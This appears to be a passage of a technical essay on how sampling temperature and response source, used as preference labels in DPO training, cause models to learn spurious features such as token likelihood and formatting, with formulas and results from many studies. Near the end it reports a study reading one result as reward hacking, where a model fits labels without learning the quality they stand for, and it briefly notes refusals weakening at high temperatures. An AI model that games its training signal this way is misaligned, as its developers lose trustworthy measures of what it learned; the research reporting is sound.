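The risk of sampling an unsuitable token at each step can rise much faster than the temperature, because a vocabulary contains so many of them. For example, if one sensible token has nearly all the probability at T = 1 and 10,000 unsuitable ones each have a chance of one in 100 million, the unsuitable tokens together account for 0.01% of the probability at T = 1, 0.7% at T = 1.3 and 4.4% at T = 1.5. The share of 200-token responses that avoid all of them falls from 98% to 25% and then to about 0.01%. Below T = 1, that share stays above 98%,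 so lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.3 makes almost no difference to it. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the same pattern as La Rosa's results.

Longer responses also have more chances to go wrong. In La Rosa's tests, a typical answer was 212 tokens long on GSM8K and 398 on MMLU-Pro. At T = 1.3, 49% of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K responses finished within the length limit. If the risk per token were the same on both tests, about 26% of its MMLU-Pro responses would have finished too. Only 14% did, though the tests differ in more than length. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell 3 points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. With its longer reasoning mode on, the score fell 10 points, in a check on just 25 questions.

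Assuming a fixed risk of error ignores that one error makes the next more likely. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) tested this in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* by measuring entropy, or how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Entropy stayed low when they raised the temperature but made the model follow text it had written under greedy decoding. It rose sharply past a certain temperature when the model continued from its own high-temperature samples. Raising the temperature flattened the probabilities equally in both cases, so the extra entropy must have come from the sampled text.

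Du and colleagues also describe the process with a simple model. After an improper token, the error chance p rises to 1 − (1 − p)^α, where α is above 1. After a proper token, it falls to p^α, but never below its starting value. With α = 2 and a starting chance of 1%, one error raises the chance to 2%, and the next proper token brings it back to 1%. From a starting chance of 20%, three errors in a row raise it to 83%, and a proper token then lowers it only to 69%. Mistakes multiply once the error chance passes some threshold, below which the text recovers from them.

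Many unlikely tokens, such as unusual synonyms that still fit, do no harm. *Control the Temperature* (2025) traces worse math performance at high temperatures to wrong tokens at a few critical positions. Its method switches between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling within one response, using greedy decoding more often when the temperature is higher or the task is harder.

### What truncation changes

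Truncation methods drop unlikely tokens before sampling, so they can prevent many of these errors. Besides top-p, La Rosa tested min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction (here 5%) of the highest probability. Another method, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature rescales all scores by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every T.

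Llama-3.1-8B scored 7% on MMLU-Pro with plain sampling at T = 1.3, averaged over several compressed versions of the model. Top-p at 0.95 raised this to 16%, min-p to 40%, and top-nσ to 49%, about the same as plain sampling at T = 0.7. When top-p was applied before temperature instead of after, accuracy was 38%, because top-p then worked on the sharper distribution and removed more tokens.

Min-p can exclude unsuitable tokens at higher temperatures than top-p can. In the earlier example with 10,000 unsuitable tokens, the sensible token's probability falls to 91% at T = 1.6, so top-p at 0.95 includes about 4,500 unsuitable tokens to reach 95%. Min-p includes none, because each one's probability is far below 5% of the highest probability.

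Truncation improved accuracy little where a model had not lost any. At T = 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain in 96 comparisons across six robust models was 3.3 points. In temperature pairs, truncation can remove the most visible difference between the two responses. With a top-p of 1.0, as in NVIDIA's recipe, there is no truncation, so a T = 1.5 response can turn into noise. With top-nσ, it would probably stay readable and differ from its partner mainly in word choice and content.

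### Vocabulary, variety and format

Lower temperatures usually narrow a text's vocabulary, but often only slightly. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) counted the different words in each stretch of 100 words in English and Czech texts by several models. Vocabulary was at least as varied at T = 1 as at T = 0 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech texts. For some models, including several from Anthropic, the variety was close to that of human texts at both settings. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), two measures of vocabulary were reasonably close to human levels at T = 1.

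Differences between repeated samples can be much larger, depending on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the first words that people and models associate with a cue. Its measure of variety averaged 38.4 for people. At T = 2, it averaged 33.8 for Mistral, 27.5 for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen.

Having a model think in a mix of languages can also increase diversity. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that diversity across 15 samples rose as temperature increased from 0.2 to 2.0, but thinking in a mix of languages at T = 1.0 gave about as much diversity as thinking in English at T = 2.0.

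As temperature rises, responses can lose the required format before they become meaningless. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), open models produced gibberish at higher temperatures but not at T = 1.5, where the researchers still had to skip more than 70% of responses because the format was wrong. The models' ratings remained largely stable. Models also refuse less consistently at high temperatures, although in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), seven models at T = 2.0 still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding.

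### Which differences would a designer want?

Almost any designer would want fewer errors, such as unfinished answers, wrong arithmetic and, when another program has to read the output, incorrect formatting. Lower temperatures reduce these errors mostly by avoiding collapse, so the benefit is largest when the rejected response is sampled well above T = 1.

Low-temperature responses can have a narrower vocabulary and get stuck in repetitive loops. Labeling these responses as preferred because of their temperature also marks those traits as preferred, even though designers rarely want a narrower vocabulary and would never want loops.

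Other differences are good or bad depending on the purpose. Someone who uses a model to score documents wants the same result each time. In one demonstration in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), Mistral Large's consistency rate across repeated runs fell from 0.911 at T = 0 to 0.611 at T = 1.5. Such consistency would be a defect in brainstorming, and it can be one in programming if tests are available to pick out a working solution. Du and colleagues gave models 128 attempts at each coding problem. At T = 0.3, the models scored on average 10.7 points below their best result, compared with 0.9 points at T = 0.9.

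The value of coherence also depends on the text's purpose, though less obviously. Coherence includes both basic readability, which nearly every purpose requires, and predictability, meaning that the reader could have expected each word. Predictability helps in code, where a surprising variable name can stop a program from running, but in fiction a surprising word may be the best one in the sentence. Most models write readable text between T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, so differences in coherence within that range are mostly differences in predictability.

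### When is coherence a confound?

A feature is spurious if it predicts the label but isn't what the designer wants. Data can show whether coherence predicts the label, but not whether the designer wants it. Only the designer's stated intent can settle that, so calling coherence a confound is incomplete without saying what the designer intended.

If the T = 1.5 response to a factual question is noise, it cannot be correct, so preferring the coherent response serves a designer who wants correct answers. At lower temperatures, this preference no longer selects for correctness. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave complete answers to about 16% of questions at both T = 0 and T = 1. If the two answers in each pair were independent, only the chosen one would be complete in 13% of pairs, only the rejected one in another 13%, and the remaining 74% would be ties. The label would carry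 no information about correctness, but the chosen response would still have the more predictable wording, so predictability is a confound.

A designer might want a poem to be original. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) sampled stories, poems and solutions to practical problems from OLMo-7B at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Its novelty score combines quality with the share of word sequences absent from the training data. The score first rose with temperature, then fell as quality dropped. A label that favours the colder poem therefore works against the designer's aim while the score is rising, but can help once the score has peaked. If the designer instead wants a nursery rhyme whose ending a child can guess, predictability is part of the aim and no longer a confound.

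A low-temperature answer to a maths problem can be fluent and wrong. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on maths, coding and reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At T = 0, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so the success rate on each question is either 0 or 1. As T rises, success rates that start at 1 fall, while those that start at 0 rise to a single peak and then fall. Average accuracy can therefore look flat while success rates on individual questions move in opposite directions.

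Suppose a model always gets a problem wrong under greedy decoding but solves it 30% of the time at T = 0.9. If the greedy response is always chosen, 30% of the pairs for that problem favour a wrong answer over a right one, and none do the reverse. Using T = 0.3 instead of greedy decoding may reduce this problem, since Orly and colleagues found that accuracy on many easy problems of this type peaks at a temperature just above 0. Where the peak is higher, the label favours fluent working over correct answers, which makes fluency a confound for a designer who wants correct answers. If the designer had asked only for clear working, the label would be right whenever the wrong solution was easier to follow.

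## Why does training pick up differences nobody intended?

The DPO loss takes two texts and a label, but the data doesn't specify which difference between the texts is the reason for the label. Training therefore puts weight on any difference that helps predict the label, whether or not the designer cares about it. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight each difference receives in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

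### Preference learning as regression on differences

The simplified model is a log-linear policy. It describes each response by a fixed list of features, φ(x, y), such as correctness, length and token likelihood (how probable the reference model finds the text). Each feature has a weight, and a response's probability grows exponentially with the weighted sum of its features:

π(y | x) ∝ exp(w · φ(x, y))

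Training can change only the weights w. Let θ be the change in the weights since training began, and let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The gap between the two implicit rewards is then β θ · Δφ, and the DPO loss for the pair becomes

−log σ(β θ · Δφ)

This is logistic regression applied to differences between responses. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Training a reward model on comparisons uses the same loss with β = 1, so the results below apply to it too.

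Moya and colleagues divide the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with the labels. They assume that people's preferences would not change if a spurious feature changed while the causal ones stayed fixed. A designer who wants good responses intends the model to learn the causal features.

At the start, θ is zero, and the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the chosen one. The first gradient step moves θ in the direction of μ, the average of Δφ over all pairs. In this step, any feature that differs on average between chosen and rejected responses gains weight in proportion to that difference.

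As the weights grow, the pairs that the model already predicts correctly have less influence on the next step. A pair's influence is 1 − σ(β θ · Δφ), which is close to 1/2 − (β θ · Δφ)/4 while the margin β θ · Δφ is small. Averaged over all pairs, the weights move in the direction

(β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ

Here Σ is a matrix, not a sum. Its diagonal holds the average squared difference in each feature, and its other entries hold the average product of the differences in two features. Training settles where the direction is zero:

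Σθ = (2/β) μ

A smaller β produces larger weights, just as it made the ideal learner move further from the reference model.

### An example with two features

Suppose a designer wants correct answers and always marks the low-temperature response as chosen. The chosen responses are correct slightly more often, with a mean difference of 0.2, and have much higher token likelihood, with a mean difference of 0.8. Both features are scaled so that their average squared difference is 1, and the average product of the two differences is 0.3. If a is the weight on correctness and b the weight on token likelihood, both in units of 2/β, the equations are

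a + 0.3b = 0.2

0.3a + b = 0.8

The solution is a ≈ −0.04 and b ≈ 0.81. The model does not learn the intended feature, correctness, even though the chosen responses are correct more often. Token likelihood contributes 0.24 to the first equation, which is more than the 0.2 that correctness would otherwise have to account for. The trained model may still answer more questions correctly, since likelier answers tend to be right in this example, but it will favour a likely wrong answer over an unlikely right one.

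If gradient descent takes small steps, the weight on correctness first rises to about 0.07, then falls and settles at −0.04. When the correctness weight peaks, the weight on token likelihood has already reached 0.45. Stopping training at that point would therefore leave a little weight on correctness and about seven times as much on likelihood.

### Mean bias and leakage

With two features scaled in this way, the weight on the spurious one is

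b = (m_s − r · m_c) / (1 − r²)

where m_c and m_s are the mean differences in the intended and the spurious feature, and r is the average product of their differences. The main theorem of Moya and colleagues covers any number of features and identifies two routes by which a spurious feature gains weight.

Mean bias occurs when the spurious feature differs on average between chosen and rejected responses, even if that feature is unrelated to the intended one. With r = 0, the formula reduces to b = m_s.

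Leakage occurs when the spurious and intended features vary together, even if the spurious feature has no average difference. With m_s = 0, m_c = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the weight on the spurious feature, likelihood, is about −0.16. It is negative because subtracting some of the likelihood difference removes the part of each correctness difference that varies with likelihood and not with the label.

In the theorem, "generically" means that either condition produces a non-zero weight except in an infinitely thin set of cases where the two effects cancel exactly. One important exception is when correctness alone drives the labels, through the Bradley–Terry model. For small weights, the mean difference in likelihood is then r times the mean difference in correctness, or 0.06 in the example instead of 0.8, and b is exactly zero. With unlimited data, the full DPO loss also makes b zero, because logistic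 regression that includes the right features recovers their true weights and gives the others none.

A simulation by Moya and colleagues fits this account. They trained a linear model on correlated features, with labels that depended only on the intended ones. The weights on the spurious features overshot their predicted values early in training and then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 steps. The first step had picked up the average difference, and later steps had to remove it.

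Real preference labels rarely meet the condition for exact cancellation, partly because judges respond to length and polish as well as correctness. A model may also lack a feature for part of what makes an answer correct, in which case training gives weight to a correlated feature instead.

### When temperature decides the label

Moya and colleagues consider labels that follow true preference, whereas the labels in temperature-labelled pairs depend on the temperature at which each response was sampled. The formula for the weights still applies, because it depends only on the averages in μ and Σ and not on how the labels were assigned.

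For one-token responses sampled at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9, the log density ratio is 2.22 times the token's log-probability. Token likelihood therefore determines the odds of being chosen, as correctness did in the exceptional case above, and the cancellation reduces the weight on correctness. If likelihood alone determined the labels in the two-feature example, correctness would have a mean difference of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and a weight of zero. The example used a mean difference of 0.2, so the weight was slightly negative.

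Mean bias is also the rule in these pairs. Any property whose average changes with temperature has a non-zero mean difference.

### How well one feature predicts the label

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show how strong this signal is. They studied datasets in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. Their proof holds for any two fixed generators that respond independently to the same prompt, so it also covers one model sampled at two temperatures.

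Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. If a share p of chosen responses and a share q of rejected responses have it, then someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses are alike, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

Suppose the chosen responses are sampled at T = 0.3 and the rejected ones at T = 0.9, and some phrase appears in 70% of the former and 30% of the latter. Only the chosen response contains the phrase in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the other 42%, both or neither contain it. Picking the response with the phrase, and guessing when the phrase doesn't distinguish them, therefore identifies the chosen response in 49% + 21% = 70% of pairs.

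The difference p − q is also the feature's entry in μ, so it sets the size of the first gradient step. Roig found that accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between temperatures, so correctness would predict the label only 51% of the time. The gap for the phrase in the example is 40 points, so its weight initially grows 20 times as fast as the weight on correctness, if the model represents both features on the same scale.

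Small stylistic differences can also add up to a strong signal. A feature found in 55% of chosen and 45% of rejected responses predicts the label with only 55% accuracy. But with 100 independent features like this, picking the response that has more of them would identify the chosen one about 92% of the time. Real features are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide the signal. Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds within any group of prompts, using that group's own shares. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems, where 70% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses use headings, and the other half ask for stories, where the shares are reversed. Across the whole dataset, half of the chosen and half of the rejected responses use headings, so headings don't predict the label. Within each group they predict it with 70% accuracy,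 and a language model can use them because the prompt shows which group it belongs to. Checking a dataset for confounds therefore requires looking at each type of prompt separately.

### Why more data does not help

The accuracy formula doesn't include dataset size. A larger dataset from the same two temperatures has the same p and q, and training on it leads to the same weights with less random error.

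Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error and a shift error. The estimation error comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. The shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training pairs and the best weights for the comparisons that arise in use, and adding training pairs doesn't change it.

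Another experiment tested a small neural network on inputs that mixed intended and spurious features. When the spurious correlation was reversed at test time, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The design made this outcome likely because the intended features were noisy measurements of quality, while one spurious feature tracked quality closely, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it.

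Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about data. They labelled pairs of responses using a known score, weighted one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They then tested reward models on pairs where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated features and 57.8% after training at a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test set would barely have shown the problem. They attribute the loss to limited data and note that unlimited data would reveal the right weights.

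The two conclusions are compatible because the labels have different causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated their labels from the features they wanted the model to learn, so a larger sample brings the model closer to those features. When the labels come from temperature, the model only learns more precisely from a larger sample how text at one temperature differs from text at the other.

### When the learned weight does harm

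A weight on a spurious feature does no harm as long as that feature keeps the same relationship to quality. In the two-feature example, the average margin on the training pairs is about 1.3, and almost all of it comes from token likelihood. If better responses still have higher likelihood by the same amount after deployment, the model will keep preferring them.

If likelihood stops being related to quality, its contribution to the margin averages zero, but it still typically shifts the margin for a given pair by about 1.6 in either direction. That is much larger than the tiny contribution from correctness, so the model's preferences become close to random with respect to quality. If the relationship reverses, the average margin falls to about −1.3 and the model tends to prefer the worse response. With several spurious features, some may keep their relationship to quality while others lose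 it, so the damage depends on how each relationship changes and on the weight the model learned for that feature.

With temperature pairs, ordinary prompts can produce a reversal. It occurs on every problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong and a less likely one is right.

### Tests on language models

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels described in text. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as building age, lobby size and street number, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 training pairs. After DPO, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs of the same kind, in 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and in 64% when the correlation was reversed.

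A model that relied only on the irrelevant details would have been wrong almost every time in the reversed test, so this one had learned to use relevant details too. Training lasted for one pass through the data, so the result may reflect what DPO learns early more than where it would end up. The model also just had to pick an option, which is much simpler than writing a response. Adding ties to the training data reduced the effect.

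Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report less alarming evidence in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They compared DPO with SFT and with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. For each of nine datasets, they made one version in which 10% of the examples had a spurious pattern and another in which 90% did. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on a wider range of examples. The table shows average accuracy (%) for five of the nine datasets, first at 10% and then at 90%.

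| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions: the chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
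| Writing: correct responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO's accuracy fell by no more than 3 points on any of the nine datasets. SFT's accuracy fell by 36 points when nearly every example trained the model to reply that there was no answer, but it rose by 10 points on one of the maths tests.

These results don't contradict the theory, partly because accuracy is an indirect measure of what a model has learned. A model can learn to insert the word "number" into every solution and still get the answers right. The chosen maths solutions were also correct and the rejected ones wrong, so correctness had a large mean difference, which it lacks in pairs sampled at temperatures 0.3 and 0.9. The DPO models may also have changed less than the SFT models, because Shuieh and colleagues trained them for one pass through the data instead of three, at about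 a seventh of the learning rate.

### Limits of the theory

The equation Σθ = (2/β)μ relies on a straight-line approximation that is accurate only for small margins. The approximate probability is off by at most 0.02 for margins up to 1 and at most 0.12 for margins up to 2. The two-feature example has an average margin of 1.3, which is already too large for the approximation to be accurate. Moya and colleagues found that the equation underestimates the weights in such cases. They correct it by multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The exact optimum confirms this when the feature differences follow a normal distribution. In the example, the exact weights are −0.12 and 2.27, about 2.8 times the approximate ones and in the same ratio.

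Long responses fall much further outside the range where the theory applies. In the earlier example with two 100-token responses, the ideal learner's margin would average 64. If some combination of features identifies the chosen response in every training pair, the loss has no finite optimum, and the weights keep growing until training stops. In that case, the theory is better at predicting which features gain weight early than how much weight they end up with.

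A log-linear policy also has fixed features, while a neural network can learn new ones during training. The hotel test suggests that the same general pattern still holds for neural networks, but nobody can read the equivalent of μ and Σ directly from a language model.

Deciding which features are spurious is also hard, because a feature that predicts the label may be one the designer wants. For example, a response sampled at T = 1.5 may omit a required formatting marker because it has started to lose coherence, and the marker then predicts the label. Curci and colleagues argue that a required marker would appear in both responses and so could not predict the label, but that holds only if both generators follow the instructions.

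Even a designer with a clear aim may be unable to separate the features in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that no analysis can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features. If every response at T = 0.3 is readable and correct and every response at T = 1.5 is noise, readability and correctness differ together in every pair. A model that learned only to write readable text would then fit those pairs as well as one that learned to answer correctly.

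## What happens when the source of a response decides the label?

Moya and colleagues planted the irrelevant details in their hotel test. When a response's source decides its label, such details don't have to be planted, because every consistent difference between the two sources helps predict the label. Several groups have trained models on pairs labelled this way, usually with a larger model's response as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. Some of the trained models improved a great deal, while others gained nothing or got worse.

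No one seems to have published the same experiment with an ordinary temperature gap, such as 0.3 versus 0.9, for text, code, speech or images.

### The closest experiments on temperature

The closest thing to a direct test is still the side experiment by Choi and colleagues, which sampled the rejected summaries at T = 5, and most of them were unusable. NVIDIA's recipe uses a more realistic temperature gap, 0.3 versus 0.9, but a judge assigns the labels and NVIDIA reports no training results.

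In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) raised the temperature to produce errors in mathematical solutions. They sampled solutions at T = 1 and kept correct ones as the chosen responses. The same model then continued each correct solution from a random step, at a temperature that began at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4. A continuation became the rejected response only if it reached a wrong answer. The temperature rose gradually because a sudden jump produced garbled strings, which contain no reasoning mistake to learn from.

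Three 7-billion-parameter models did better when trained on these pairs plus ordinary ones, in which both solutions were sampled at T = 1, than on the ordinary pairs alone. But the added rejected text was wrong as well as sampled at a higher temperature, and its errors started after a known step, so the gain is poor evidence about the effect of temperature. The temperature difference may still have contributed. If temperature alone had decided the labels, the one-token formula would give an exponent of 1.9 at β = 0.1 for a chosen temperature of 1 and a rejected temperature of 1.1, and 3.9 if the rejected temperature were 1.4.

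*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* samples both responses in a pair at the same temperature and tests different values for it. Gemma2-2b-it scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, as the temperature fell toward 0.9. Below that, the responses became too similar and training suffered. *G-Zero* (2026) samples both responses from the same weights at T = 0.7 and uses DPO to train a model to internalise hints. It keeps the half of the pairs with the smaller measured gap, partly because a large gap conflicts with DPO's pull toward the reference model.

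### What carries over from model size?

The best evidence on source labels comes from pairs of models that differ in size. The density-ratio theorem and the accuracy formula of Curci and colleagues apply to these pairs as well as to temperature pairs.

A 3-billion-parameter model has learned facts and procedures that a 1-billion-parameter model lacks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solves 75.7% of GSM8K problems and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solves 44.4%, so on problems like these, correctness alone would identify the larger model's answer about 66% of the time. By contrast, a model has the same weights at T = 0.3 as at T = 0.9, and correctness would hardly do better than chance at identifying the answer sampled at the lower temperature.

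Two models of different sizes can also format their responses differently, while one model sampled at two temperatures has the same formatting tendencies and varies mainly in how reliably it follows them. Temperature pairs are therefore likely to differ less in both quality and style, but experiments on model size cannot determine which difference shrinks more.

### Learning from two weak models

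Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for source labels in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that solves 76.0% of GSM8K problems, to prefer answers by Llama-3.2-3B to answers by Llama-3.2-1B. Nobody checked whether the answers were right. The trained model solved 81.5% of the problems, more than Llama-3.2-3B did. Supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B's answers made Tülu worse.

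The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 61.1. When the responses came from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, the average reached 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's original preference data. That dataset contains responses from much larger models, and labelling it with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between two responses the delta. They hypothesize that a delta can be enough to improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes.

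Another of their experiments is closer to temperature pairs, because the model in training wrote the chosen responses itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. DPO that preferred its own greedy answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Fine-tuning on its own answers gave 62.7. The gain from DPO is small, but it can't have come from imitating better answers, because the training data had none better than the model's own. The rejected answers still came from a different model, whereas both responses in a temperature pair come from the same one.

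A theorem in the same paper suggests why that could matter. It concerns classifiers that sort points into two classes by which side of a boundary they fall on. Each model is a vector that sets the boundary, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the correct one. One teacher supplies the chosen labels and a weaker teacher supplies the rejected ones, so training pushes the student's vector toward the first teacher's and away from the second's.

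Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between the correct arrow and those of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. With suitable training settings and enough dimensions, the student very probably improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

where s measures how far the push points toward mistakes that the student already makes. For example, a student with a cosine of 0.8 is about 80% accurate, and teachers with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 are about 70% and 63% accurate. The left side is then 0.072, so training helps if s is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, the mistakes of unrelated models point in nearly unrelated directions. This keeps s close to zero, and two weak teachers can improve a stronger student.

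Geng and colleagues do not apply their model to temperature, but their training rule is easy to extend to it. Suppose the student supplies both labels, drawing one at a low temperature and the other at a high one. If the student is better than chance, the colder labels are right more often, so there is a delta in quality. But the two sets of labels differ only in how closely they follow the student's own weight vector, so the average update points exactly along that vector and lengthens it without changing its direction. The student becomes more confident, but its most likely answer to every question stays the same. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but the example shows that a difference in average quality is not always enough to teach a model anything new.

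### Learning a pure style difference

Geng and colleagues also tested a difference unrelated to quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response before training. The table shows the average after training.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
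| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | none used | 2.9 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in its examples. DPO instead extrapolated the difference between the two responses until the model turned nearly every word into a heading. An ideal learner overshoots in the same way when β is small.

The network learned something general about headings from its training responses, none of which had 81 headings. Temperature-labelled pairs also differ consistently in token likelihood, and a model trained on them could extend that difference well beyond the chosen temperature.

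### What do reasoning models learn from?

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied source labels to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions by s1-7B to solutions by s1-3B, without checking any answers. Its mathematics scores improved about as much as they did with pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. When they kept s1-3B for the rejected solutions and used stronger models for the chosen ones, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and programming scores rose.

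Lee and colleagues then removed the difference in source by having one model, Nemotron-4B, write every solution to 3,500 problems. They trained Nemotron-8B on each combination of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training. Right-over-wrong pairs raised this to 73.0% and wrong-over-wrong pairs to 71.9%. The other two combinations fell in between, so even training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones improved its score.

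Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The wrong-over-right result fits this explanation poorly, because wrong solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average. If the contrast between the solutions caused the gain, reversing it should have caused a loss, as it did when Geng and colleagues swapped their labels. Gains in both directions suggest that part of the improvement came from something the runs shared regardless of the labels. The best and worst combinations also differ by only 1.1 points.

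In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues again labeled pairs by source, preferring s1-32B's solutions to s1-3B's. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and they trained on the pairs that differed most in each one. Step coherence, meaning that each step follows logically from the one before, was the most consistently useful quality. Training on as few as 5,000 selected pairs matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500.

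This kind of coherence differs from the predictability that separates text sampled at T = 0.3 from text sampled at T = 0.9, because a step can be invalid even when its wording is familiar, or valid even when few readers would have expected it. The experiment therefore supports choosing logically coherent solutions, but not choosing low-temperature ones for their smoother wording.

### When one pair of models writes everything

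Curci and colleagues got much worse results from the same labelling rule. They first trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on a preference dataset made for it, in which many models had written the responses and a judge had ranked them. This raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75. They then made five new versions of the dataset with the same prompts. In each, one larger model wrote all the chosen responses and one smaller model wrote all the rejected ones. Training on these versions changed the benchmark average by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean change of −0.14.

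Six other models did no better with source labels. When the labels always preferred Qwen3-4B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's, three of the models got worse and the other three improved less than they had with the judged data.

During training, however, the source-labelled pairs looked like the better data. Their reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, was about 27 points higher. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model fits the labels without learning the quality they are meant to reflect. The gap alone does not prove this, because responses from two fixed sources contain many clues to their origin, whereas a judge's verdicts contain noise. Source labels would therefore be easier to predict even if the clues did no damage.

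To check whether style could supply those clues, they trained a simple classifier on solutions to GSM8K problems, using only 11 formatting features such as bold text, numbered lists and the marker before the final answer. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly picked chosen response above a randomly picked rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. Guessing would give 50%. All the responses were sampled at T = 0.2. At such a low temperature, a model uses its preferred format nearly every time, which probably made the two sources easier to tell apart.

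A direct test would be to remove these style differences and repeat the training. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical for a large mixed dataset, where the features that reveal the source vary with the type of prompt. Instead, they used more generators, reasoning that no single habit would then match the label across the whole dataset. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, and the model from the higher tier always wrote the chosen response. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

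| Trained model | One pair of generators (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators closed 34% and 39% of the gap to the judged data for the first two models, 16% for the third and none for Mistral-7B. This fits the explanation that fixed habits do harm, but the new generators also differed from the old ones in ability, so the result does not isolate the effect of those habits.

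### The same responses with different labels

The comparison with the original dataset changed both the responses and the labels, but Huang and Goyal changed only the labels in *DCRM*. For each of 60,000 prompts, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In one dataset a reward model picked the winner, and in the other the response from Gemma, the stronger model, always won. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B.

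| Benchmark | Before training | Reward-model labels | Source labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | 14.15 | 20.01 | 10.31 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected (%) | 15.34 | 21.61 | 8.20 |
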